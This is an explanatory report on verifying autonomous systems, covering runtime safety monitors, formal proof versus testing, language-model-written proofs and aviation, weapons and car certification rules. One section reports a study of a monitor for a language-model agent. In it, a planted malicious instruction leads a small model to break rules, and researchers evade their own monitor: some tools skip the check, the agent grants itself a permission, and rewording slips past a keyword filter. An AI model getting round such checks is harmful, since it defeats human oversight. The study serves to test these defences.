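The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test new control software. In September 2023, learned controllers flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The controllers had learned to fight through "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

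Safety pilots on board could disengage the software at any time, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that they never had to during the dogfights. The aircraft also had automatic safety trips. A safety pilot named Gray told The Air Current that the team left these unchanged for the "completely unproven robots", so every test counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. The team also set conditions for breaking off a fight, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, according to *Autonomy for the World*, a page by Shield AI, one of the participating companies. The team flew defensive manoeuvres before attacking ones.

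The arrangement let the teams change software quickly. Edwards Air Force Base reports that they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. That would hardly have been possible if every change had required a new safety proof for the controller. The teams needed precautions because the controllers did not fly exactly as they had in simulation. DARPA (2023), the American defence research agency that ran the programme, said the differences were expected and had caused no major problems.

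These flights are good evidence that engineers can safely test unverified controllers behind a trusted layer of protection, but weaker evidence that automatic protection is enough by itself, since two people were on board to correct its mistakes.

### Monitoring a language-model agent

Language-model agents act by calling software tools, for example to plan a route or send a file. A monitor can check every call before it takes effect, but a sequence of calls may be forbidden even though each call is harmless by itself. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a sequence by an agent that organises medical evacuations: it requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the cargo notes and sends the aircraft across.

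Their monitor therefore keeps a history and checks three kinds of rules, which cover where things may go, the order of actions, and the contents of a text. It tries each call on a copy of the simulated world and carries it out only if the result breaks no rule. This takes about 5 microseconds per call, not counting the language model's time.

In the main test, the agent had to deliver a casualty's record quickly to a medical facility, without knowing the rules about who may receive it. The researchers ran 400 simulated missions with and without the monitor:

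| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Missions with a violation | 77% | 0% |
| Records delivered | 100% | 85% |

The monitor refused at least one call in each of 308 missions. In 248 of these (80.5%), the agent found a permitted way to deliver the record, typically with two extra tool calls. It gave up in the other 60, where it could not reach any permitted facility.

However, the planner in these 400 missions was a fixed script, not a language model. The researchers also tested a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, in 12 missions under each condition. When they planted a malicious instruction in its input, it broke a rule in 6 of 12 missions without the monitor and in none with it. Zero violations in 12 missions is still compatible with a violation rate of up to 24%. The monitor also refused an average of 4.6 calls per mission when there was no malicious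 instruction, so it interfered with legitimate work.

The 0% violation rate in the larger test is less impressive than it looks, because the monitor enforces the same rules that define a violation and can observe the entire simulated world. The researchers' attempts to get around their own monitor were more informative. They found that three tools could put a record in a forbidden place without passing through the relevant check, and that the agent could grant itself the permission that a rule required. The rules were correct in both cases. The researchers closed these gaps, but the check on text content still only looks for words on a fixed list, so different wording gets past it.

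The fall in deliveries illustrates another objection, that a monitor guarantees safety but not success. Here the agent could have completed the lost 15% of missions only by breaking a rule, so failure was the right outcome. In other cases the main controller may simply be poor, and a car that keeps triggering its fallback will be safe but stopped most of the time. Hobbs and colleagues accept this point, and say that runtime assurance should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, not replace it. Engineers still have to test how often the system completes its mission, although a failure in those tests now causes delay rather than deaths.

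### Faulty sensors and missing fallbacks

A monitor that uses the same sensors as the main controller is subject to the same sensor errors. A monitor that relied on the 2023 Moon lander's false altitude estimate would have allowed its slow descent. Wider margins can compensate for small errors. If the measured distance to the obstacle can be wrong by 2 m, the car's monitor can switch at 37.3 m instead of 35.3 m. But no margin helps if the sensors miss the obstacle.

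Engineers usually give the monitor its own sensor, such as a radar beside the main controller's camera. This helps to the extent that the two sensors fail on different obstacles. Engineers also add checks that each sensor is still sending data and that its values are plausible. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs can also trigger the switch to the fallback. Auto GCAS doesn't act if a system it depends on has failed, because with a faulty navigation unit it might roll upside down and pull the aircraft into the ground. Not acting is reasonable when a pilot can take over, but a drone without a pilot needs a fallback that works without the failed sensor.

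Some vehicles also have no obvious safe state. A car can usually stop and a small drone can hover, but an aeroplane has to keep moving. Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in a safe area or, if the vehicle is a spacecraft near another one, entering an orbit that passes around the other at a safe distance without using fuel. Circling uses fuel, so the monitor has to switch while the aeroplane can still reach a runway. Even a car can't safely stop on a railway crossing, so the monitor must keep it from entering until there is room to leave on the other side.

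A safety monitor can't protect a mission by aborting it after the point of no return. A Moon lander close to the surface may have too little fuel to climb back to orbit, so landing is its only option. For that part of the flight, engineers have to verify the landing controller itself.

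## How do formal proof and testing compare on the same system?

Before a mission, engineers can prove that a controller works, test it or do both. For a few systems, researchers have published results from both methods, so readers can compare which errors each one finds and misses.

### Remote Agent

In May 1999, a program called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA space probe. It made its own plan from a set of goals instead of following a list of commands from Earth. Its Executive component then carried out the plan, running many tasks at once.

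Two years earlier, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center had model-checked part of the Executive. This part kept a table of locks so that one task couldn't turn a camera off while another needed it on. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how the group reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. They used it to check whether every task releases its locks before it ends, and whether a task always stops when a condition it relies on no longer holds.

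The checker, SPIN, explored up to 200,000 states in at most 20 seconds and helped the group find five errors. Four were *concurrency errors*, which occur only when tasks interrupt one another at particular moments. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them. But testing did uncover 100 to 200 other bugs in 18 months.

About 20 hours after Remote Agent took over the probe, it failed to shut down the ion engine as expected, according to SpaceDaily. Two tasks in the Executive had stopped in a *deadlock*:

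1. Task A compared an event counter with the last value it had seen. The counter hadn't changed, so A decided to sleep until the next event.
2. Before A fell asleep, task B signalled an event. The signal had no effect, because it could wake only a task that was already asleep.
3. A went to sleep. B was waiting for a signal from A, so both waited forever.

A deadlock is the extreme case of a late command, since the command never comes. This one could happen only if the event arrived in the short gap between A's decision and its sleep. It had not occurred in more than 300 hours of system-level testing. The journalist McHale quotes a team member as saying they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it.

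By the zero-failure bound, 3,000 clean runs support a failure rate below one in 1,000 runs, yet the program failed on its first run in space. That could be bad luck, but a better explanation, from Havelund and colleagues, is that the order in which tasks run is very sensitive to the operating system and to whatever else is running, so the flight wasn't another trial of the same kind. A model checker tries every order of events that the model allows, so it doesn't depend on luck here.

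The checker had found the same mistake in 1997 in another part of the Executive. After that check ended, programmers wrote the code that later failed in flight, and nobody model-checked it.

After the failure, the Ames group gave itself a weekend to find the bug without help from the flight team. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others modelled these lines in Java, and by Sunday morning the checker had reported the deadlock. People on both sides of this work already suspected the bug because they had recognised the pattern from 1997, and the checker demonstrated that they were right.

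The 1997 check took about 12 person-weeks of modelling and one week of verification. The group simplified the code by hand without proving that the simplifications preserved every error, so the program could have contained errors that were missing from the model.

### ACAS X

ACAS X warns airline pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold back. It belongs to the same family as the small networks in the VerticalCAS benchmark. Its designers used the probabilities of how two aircraft might move to calculate a huge table of scores for the possible advisories, minimising the chance that the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Researchers had studied such systems through simulation and stress testing before *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues,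 2015) added a proof.

They used a *hybrid-systems* model, which combines continuous motion with separate decisions such as a new advisory. The work had three steps:

1. For each advisory, they wrote a formula for its safe region, the set of relative positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory avoids the other aircraft.
2. They proved, with a theorem prover called KeYmaera, that an aircraft never comes too close if every advisory it receives is safe by this formula.
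3. They compared the formula with the advisory at each of the table's 648.6 billion grid points.

The proof covers infinitely many positions and speeds and doesn't depend on the table. It also makes the comparison feasible, because checking each point takes only some arithmetic rather than a simulation of every possible future.

For a pilot who takes 3 seconds to react, 2.3% of the points (about 15 billion) were counterexamples, where the table's advisory was not provably safe but another advisory was. The other 97.7% is not a measure of safety, because it includes points where no advisory could be proved safe.

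In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 50 ft/s. Another is 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher, descending at 50 ft/s. The horizontal distance shrinks by 180 ft/s, so they meet after 22.2 s. If both carry on, they pass through the same altitude after 12 s, while still far apart, and are 1,022 feet apart vertically when they meet. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who levels off at a quarter of gravity (8.04 ft/s²) rises only another 50²/(2 × 8.04) = 155 feet, while the other aircraft descends 1,111 feet. The vertical gap when they meet is

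155 + 1,111 − 1,200 = 66 feet.

The advisory turned a safe crossing into a near collision. A major cause was the table's inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, so the developers began improving that estimate.

The 2.3% is not a collision rate, because the grid is denser where encounters are more dangerous and includes rare situations, such as an aircraft climbing at 10,000 feet per minute. The model also assumes that the pilot follows an advisory forever, although in many counterexamples ACAS X would later correct the advisory. Engineers still need simulations to find out how often the counterexamples matter, and Jeannin and colleagues proposed turning them into simulation tests.

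Other assumptions make the proof too optimistic, namely that the sensors are perfect, neither aircraft turns, and the intruder never changes speed. The comparison also leaves out everything between grid points, where ACAS X interpolates. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, object that severe restrictions on the intruder's manoeuvres limit what such analyses guarantee in real encounters. Their later proof addresses those restrictions.

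### Bugs in software that comes with a proof

Programmers can also prove properties of the finished program and have another program check every step of the proof. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three programs of this kind. Each runs on several computers that exchange messages and keep copies of the same data. The researchers found 16 bugs:

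| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that each request arrives in one piece, and crashed when one didn't |
| Specification | 2 | The researchers switched off the protection against carrying out a request twice, and the program still passed |
| Verification tools | 3 | A script stopped reading the prover's output too early, so any program could pass if the prover crashed |
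| Proved protocols | 0 | – |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. One arose because the proof didn't cover how much memory a calculation needs. If a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the server helping it ran out of memory and crashed.

The empty last row is impressive because these protocols are notoriously hard to program, and the researchers found many reported protocol bugs in mature, unverified systems. But three research prototypes are a small sample. The study also doesn't show which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources. Jones (2017) objects in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, that a fair comparison would do so.

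Proving a protocol's design correct also protects much less than proving the code correct. Antithesis, which sells software testing, discusses bugs in several implementations of Raft, one of the protocols in the study. Raft has a formal specification, but these implementations depend on how their programmers interpreted it.

Fonseca and colleagues built a test kit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. It is used mainly to test the parts next to the proved code, not the proved code itself, which seems a sensible way to divide the work between proof and testing.

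### The two methods side by side

| | Formal proof | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A property holds in every run of the model | The failure rate is probably below some limit |
| Inputs covered | All that the model allows, such as every order of events | Those that occurred in the tests |
| Assumptions | The specification, model, tools and connecting code are right | The trials are independent and resemble real use, and the testers notice every failure |
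| Cost | Mainly expert time, such as 12 person-weeks to model part of Remote Agent | Rises with the reliability claimed, up to 3 × 10⁹ clean hours for an airliner's target |
| How it fails | An assumption is false, and the proof gives no sign of it | A rare failure never occurs during the tests |
| Timing | Only what the model includes: the order of events for Remote Agent, the pilot's reaction time for ACAS X | Real delays on real hardware, but perhaps not the longest |

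### Which evidence should carry more weight?

Some engineers consider proof essential where failures must be extremely rare. Their best argument is that testing can't demonstrate such low failure rates in any realistic amount of time, whereas a model checker finds a deadlock just as easily whether it would occur once in a hundred runs or once in a trillion.

A proof supports a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour only if its assumptions are almost certain. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one of them is wrong, in which case the system would fail once in 10,000 hours. The expected failure rate is then 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the target. Given the study of verified software, 1% looks optimistic. Proof may well be necessary at this level, since it removes errors that testing can't find, but it isn't sufficient.

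Sifakis and Harel (2022) argue in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate a complete autonomous system. Such a system has to interpret ambiguous sensor data and act among people and other machines whose number and behaviour keep changing. Nobody has an adequate model of all this, and a formal proof needs one. The ACAS X proof supports their point, since it had to leave out sensor errors and turns even though it considered only two aircraft.

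But testing without a model has a similar problem, because testers normally decide when they have done enough by measuring how much of a model their tests cover. Sifakis and Harel accept that autonomous systems will require much more powerful testing methods and new criteria for success. They also favour designs that combine learned parts with conventional ones, so their argument still allows for proofs about the parts. They seem to be right about the whole vehicle for now.

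Others hold that proof and testing check different things. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, written for a company that does formal verification, stress that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. A program can therefore have a correct proof and still crash. On this view, proof belongs to verification, and real-world trials belong mainly to validation.

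In practice, the kinds of errors that proof and testing find overlap. Remote Agent's tests found mostly ordinary mistakes that a proof might also have caught, and the ACAS X proof exposed a poor estimate of the real world. Whoever decides whether the vehicle may operate also needs a single judgement based on all the evidence.

### Combining a proof with clean operation

*Conservative Bayesian inference* is a way to reach such a judgement. Suppose engineers have proved that a controller never sends a dangerous command, and they are 90% confident that the specification, model and tools are all correct. The failure rate is zero if they are, but it could be anything if any of them is wrong. The controller then runs for t = 10,000 hours without a failure.

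An ordinary Bayesian calculation would require the engineers to say how likely every possible failure rate was beforehand, which they can rarely justify. The conservative version uses only the 90% and assumes the worst about the rest. If the remaining 10% all falls on one failure rate r per hour, a faulty controller survives t hours with probability e^(−rt), and the chance of a failure in the next hour is about

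0.1 × r × e^(−rt) / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−rt)).

| Failure rate if the proof is wrong | Chance that it is wrong, after 10,000 clean hours | Chance of failure in the next hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 0.0005% | 0.005 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 3.9% | 3.9 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 9.1% | 0.9 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 9.9% | 0.1 in a million |

A high failure rate would almost certainly have caused a failure by now, and a low one adds little risk. The worst case is in between, at about one failure in 9,600 hours, which gives 3.9 in a million. Spreading the 10% over several rates never gives a higher figure, so the engineers can use this one as an upper limit. For a test of t hours, the limit is about 0.039/t.

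Without the proof, Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, would put the risk of failure in the next hour at about 1/t after t hours of clean operation, or 100 in a million after 10,000 hours. Lowering that risk as much as the proof does would take about 25 times as much clean operation. The proof also raises the chance of surviving another 10,000 hours from 50% to at least 97%.

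To bring the risk below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the engineers would still need 39 million failure-free hours, which is four and a half years for a fleet of 1,000. If they could reduce doubt about the proof's assumptions enough to justify 99% confidence in it, 3.7 million hours would be enough.

The calculation gives no basis for choosing the 90%. All three programs that Fonseca and colleagues studied had a flaw in the specification, tools or connecting code, so 90% would have been too high for them. The clean hours must also resemble future use, as in any test. A single dangerous command would reduce the 90% to zero, because it would show a flaw in the chain.

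### Proofs written by a language model

Proofs of finished software have been rare mainly because they take so much work. The machine-checked proofs for the CompCert compiler are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic greatly reduced the work that formal proof requires. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (software that other programs use). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

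The project also compares proof and testing directly. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for *fuzzing*, or running a program on many automatically generated inputs to make it crash. Claude's proofs started from the same tests. A fuzz test tries inputs one at a time and can't cover every input under 64 MB, because the number of them has more than 150 million digits. Claude had to prove that none of them causes a crash.

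According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One bug let certain inputs overflow a memory buffer in libexpat, a widely used library. The proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

Nobody has to read 180 million lines of proof, because a program can check them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small proof checker rejects every invalid step and the model has to try again. The software around the checker also needs checking, since one script passed programs after the prover had crashed.

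The guarantee has limits that the checker can't remove. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 specified entry points to the libraries, on a model of one type of processor (RISC-V) and the Linux operating system. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. A library can satisfy this property and still calculate the wrong altitude or take a minute to answer.

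OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data-compression library, follows its published standard. This much stronger result was possible because the standard defines the correct behaviour, whereas no such standard defines which camera images contain a pedestrian.

For autonomous vehicles, proofs that take little effort to produce could be most useful for the code that connects a controller to its sensors and network, which hand-written proofs have often not covered. Tolmach and Klaus say that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. Claude could perhaps have proved that the altitude filter on the 2023 Moon lander met its specification, but the lander would still have crashed.

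## What evidence do regulators and standards accept?

An aviation authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), has to approve an airliner before it can carry passengers. For software, both accept evidence gathered according to DO-178C, guidelines that an international committee published in 2011. DO-178C assumes that engineers can trace a program's behaviour to written requirements. For trained neural networks, the authorities are still working out what evidence to ask for instead.

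### Software that people wrote

DO-178C starts from the worst thing an error in the software could do to the aircraft. That determines the software's *development assurance level* (DAL), which in turn determines how much evidence the developers need:

| Level | Worst effect of an error | Usual limit for such failures, per flight hour | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
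| A | Catastrophic (loss of the aircraft) | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous (a few deaths or serious injuries) | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major (much more work for the crew, perhaps injuries) | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 26 | No set share of the code |

Software at a fifth level, E, can't affect safety, and DO-178C asks nothing of it.

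Approval at level A of DO-178C means that the developers met 71 objectives, such as tracing every requirement to the code that implements it. DO-178C attaches no failure rate to any level, so approval doesn't mean that anyone has shown the software to fail less often than once in a billion hours. The failure limits come from separate rules for whole aircraft systems.

Suppose a program warns the pilot if the aircraft is below 50 m and the landing gear is up. At level C, one test with both conditions true is enough, because it runs every statement. Level B needs a second test in which the warning stays off. Level A needs three tests: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up. Together, these tests show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

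DO-178C covers timing only briefly. Developers have to consider the worst-case execution time when they review the code, test on the real hardware whether the program meets its time limits, and report the remaining time margin and how they measured it. They can use static analysis or measurement, as long as they persuade the certification authority that the method is good enough.

A supplement called DO-333 lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal proof. The method has to be sound, and the developers have to justify its assumptions. Airbus has used proofs instead of tests to check individual routines in some of the A380's software. Developers must still test the software on the real computer, because a proof about the code doesn't cover the hardware it runs on.

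EASA issued AMC 20-193 for multicore processors in 2022, and the FAA issued an equivalent in 2024. Developers have to identify the interference channels through which one core can slow another and show how they limit the effect of each. They also have to verify that every program has enough time when all the software runs together in its final configuration. If the platform reliably isolates programs from one another, developers may determine each program's worst-case execution time separately.

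### What breaks down for a trained network

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for three aircraft and equipment makers, explain why this scheme doesn't fit trained networks. A network's code is a short program that repeatedly multiplies and adds. The network's behaviour comes from its weights, and nobody can identify which weights implement a requirement such as detecting an obstacle.

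Measuring how much of the code the tests run also stops being useful for neural networks. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage even if the network gives the wrong answer to every other input.

In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA proposes *learning assurance*, which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. Developers have to define the operating domain, show that the data represent it, and test the network on data they didn't use for training. They then check the version that will run in the aircraft.

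EASA's checks include testing the network on every pair of values of the parameters that define the domain. Suppose ten parameters, such as light, rain and the state of the runway markings, can each take four values. There are about a million (4¹⁰) combinations but only 720 (45 × 16) pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair. But those tests might never combine darkness, heavy rain and worn markings, so a network that fails only when all three occur together could pass.

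EASA also wants a numerical limit on how much worse the network could perform in service than in tests. With 15,000 independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured rate. Lowering that limit to a tenth of a point takes 1.5 million images. Both figures assume that the images in service resemble the test images.

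### Europe's position in late 2026

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1, the system assists a person who makes the decisions. At Level 2, it can act by itself, but a person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3, it has full authority, with a person monitoring remotely or not involved at all.

Three documents cover these systems, and none of them is yet a binding rule:

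| Document | Position | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07, a proposed regulation | Published November 2025; comments closed March 2026 | Levels 1 and 2 |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published June 2026; comments closed August 12 | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules and knowledge) |
| ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard | Listed as a draft, with publication planned for December 31, 2026 | Networks trained on labelled examples and then frozen, up to level C |

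The proposed regulation responds to the European Union's AI Act and sets general requirements for all of aviation. A second proposal will apply those requirements to particular areas, such as aircraft design and air traffic control. In September, EASA had not yet published its responses to comments on the first proposal (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that it doesn't permit a system to learn in service in certified environments. Developers may retrain a network offline and install the new version through a controlled, documented process. This policy would rule out using a network like the one on NASA's F-15, which learned in flight, on a certified aircraft.

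On timing, the 2024 concept paper mostly refers developers to existing guidance, including AMC 20-193 for multicore processors. But EASA says this guidance doesn't account for the complicated interference inside GPUs, which will need their own guidance. The paper also calls for tests on the final hardware, connected to the real sensors or representative ones. These tests can reveal delays that never appear on a developer's computer, though they may still miss the longest delays.

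The paper gives formal methods a narrower role than one might expect. EASA expects developers to need them, or similarly specialised methods, to show that converting a trained network into its final form hasn't damaged its important properties. Such damage can happen, as it did with the robot controller whose two compiled copies gave opposite commands.

EASA also limits how much can depend on a network. It will initially accept supervised learning (training on labelled examples) only for components at level C or below, and unsupervised learning only at level D. This excludes, for now, any network whose error could by itself destroy an aircraft.

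The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter limit. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work. Its position conflicts with Level 2, where the system can make some decisions under supervision.

EASA (2026) describes Issue 03 as opening the way to operations without the human user present. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), Issue 03 would also let a system that makes flying safer overall qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where a failure could be catastrophic. This addresses a drawback of the existing rules, which consider the harm a failure could do but give no credit for accidents prevented. That credit would matter for a system like Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic recovery system.

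### A shared standard in draft

Unless EASA and the FAA agree on a method for certifying trained networks, manufacturers may have to prepare separate evidence for each regulator. The standards organisations EUROCAE and SAE International have been working on such a method since 2019, under the names ED-324 and ARP6983.

August 2025 slides from the joint committee (SAE International & EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft, with a later target of December 31, 2026.

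The first edition will leave out reinforcement learning, networks that keep learning, all applications above level C, information security and human factors. EUROCAE plans a report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

The draft also differs slightly from EASA's position. For air traffic control software, which has its own scale of levels, the draft goes one level higher than EASA said it would initially accept.

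### The FAA learns from individual projects

EASA is writing general requirements before the first approvals, while the FAA agrees on evidence with each applicant and plans to generalise later. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, which are frozen before use, from "learning" ones. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first approvals will cover only frozen networks.

The paper's main example comes from Collins Aerospace, where one author works. The company replaced a slow calculation with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The pilot makes the decision, so the function is only level D. Collins described the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed in writing on how this kind of evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

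The project shows that an authority can approve evidence for a trained network without a new regulation. But it is weak evidence that an authority would approve a network that controls an aircraft, because this network recommends altitudes to a pilot, who can ignore them, and a bad recommendation mostly wastes fuel.

Another approach is to have a safety monitor check the network's commands and switch to a fallback when one is dangerous. ASTM F3269, an industry standard first published in 2017, describes how to do this for aircraft. Under the standard, developers build the monitor, the switch and the fallback to the level of assurance that the danger requires, and can then rely on them to contain a complex function that they can't fully verify. They still have to persuade the authority that the monitor detects every dangerous command in time.

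### Weapons

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapons with autonomous functions to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It calls for verification, validation and realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field, although the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

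The directive requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the period and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing. This time limit applies to how long the weapon may act, unlike a braking deadline, which limits how long a car may wait before it brakes.

Unlike EASA's proposal, the directive doesn't ban changes caused by machine learning, but it requires new testing when such changes alter how the weapon operates. This requirement would be hard to meet for a weapon that learned continuously. The directive also sets no numerical limit on failures, so reviewers have to judge how much testing is enough.

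### Road vehicles

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority has to approve a driverless car's software before sale. States can impose their own conditions, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways. Most of the detailed technical expectations come from voluntary standards.

ISO 26262 covers dangers caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each danger by severity (up to 3), how often the car is in a situation where it could cause harm (up to 4), and how hard it would be for people to avoid that harm (up to 3). A total of 10 leads to the strictest level, D, and each point below 10 lowers the level by one step. For example, a brake fault that could kill someone in an everyday situation, but where most drivers could prevent the accident, scores 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, for level C. If the car has no driver, the score for avoiding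 harm rises to 3 and the level rises to D.

The standard also requires the car to reach a safe state before a fault can cause harm. If the braking car's camera freezes just as an obstacle comes into view, the brakes must act within 583 ms. They need 270 ms of that, which leaves 313 ms to notice the fault and send the command. A monitor that waits for ten missing frames at 30 frames a second takes 333 ms, which is too slow.

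A camera can also fail to show a pedestrian against low sun even when it has no fault. ISO 21448 covers such dangers. Engineers who follow it reduce the risk from known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on data, training and safety arguments for AI in cars.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires an *assurance case*, which consists of a claim, the reasons to believe it and the evidence for each reason. The standard does not require a set number of test miles.

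### An assurance case for a braking deadline

For the braking car, one claim could be:

*At speeds up to 20 m/s, the brakes act within 583 ms of the moment when a stationary obstacle comes within 45 m.*

The argument is that the signal passes through four stages in turn, so the claim holds if the limits for the stages and the handovers between them add up to no more than 583 ms:

| Part of the claim | Time | Evidence | What could prove it wrong |
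|---|---|---|---|
| The image reaches the computer | 120 ms | One frame interval of 33 ms, plus a limit of 87 ms on exposure and transfer from the camera's design and tests | The camera drops a frame |
| The network answers, or a timer orders braking | 110 ms | Analysis and tests of a separate timer circuit | The same power failure stops both |
| The planner sends a command | 60 ms | Static WCET analysis and a response-time calculation | The processor model is wrong |
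| The brakes act | 270 ms | Tests on many cars, hot and cold | The tests left out worn brakes |
| Handovers between stages | 23 ms | Analysis of the message schedule | Another device floods the network |

The timer in the second row makes the case much stronger. Without it, the engineers would have to show that the neural network is never late, and even 83 hours of testing without a late frame couldn't rule out an average of one every 28 hours. With the timer, a late answer causes braking, so meeting the deadline no longer depends on the network's WCET. The engineers must also show that unnecessary braking doesn't cause too many rear-end crashes.

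A reviewer can challenge any row. Suppose the brakes were tested only down to 0 °C, and in a new test at −20 °C they take 320 ms. The total rises to 633 ms, so a car travelling at 20 m/s would hit the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s. The engineers could fix the brakes. Or, provided the road still allows braking at 6 m/s², they could limit the speed to 19.7 m/s in such cold and would then have to add that limit to the claim.

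Even a flawless version of this case doesn't show that the car is safe, because the network could output "clear road" within 110 ms when the road isn't clear. The claim that it recognises the obstacle at 45 m is separate, and the evidence for it would be much weaker.

An assurance case can also end up merely justifying a decision already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe. The last column of the table partly guards against this, because whoever prepares the case must state there what would prove them wrong.

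### Does a good process show that a system is safe?

A developer can follow every step of a standard and still produce a dangerous system. A process that starts from an estimate of how severe a failure would be can't correct that estimate if it is wrong. The flight-control software in Boeing's 737 MAX worked as specified when it repeatedly pushed the nose down before two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. It was responding to data from a single faulty sensor. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would respond correctly.

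Bezzecchi and colleagues report a related concern from the FAA, that the draft ED-324 emphasises how developers build a network over how well the finished network works. The FAA lists six characteristics of the finished network that it wants evidence about, including expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. None of the six concerns timing, so a network could do well on all of them and still answer too late.

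Defenders of process evidence reply that no realistic amount of testing can confirm a failure limit as low as level A's. They can also point out that, over decades of conventional airborne software, investigators have rarely blamed an accident on code that failed to carry out its requirements. The ED-324 committee adds that its process takes results into account, since performance requirements for the whole system guide the work.

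This is a good reply for hand-written software at level A. It is weaker for trained networks, which have no comparable service record. The FAA's demand is also more practical for them. At level C, the highest level the draft standard allows, the usual limit is one failure in 100,000 hours. Supporting that figure takes 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 test computers could complete in about four months if the tests were independent and resembled real flights.
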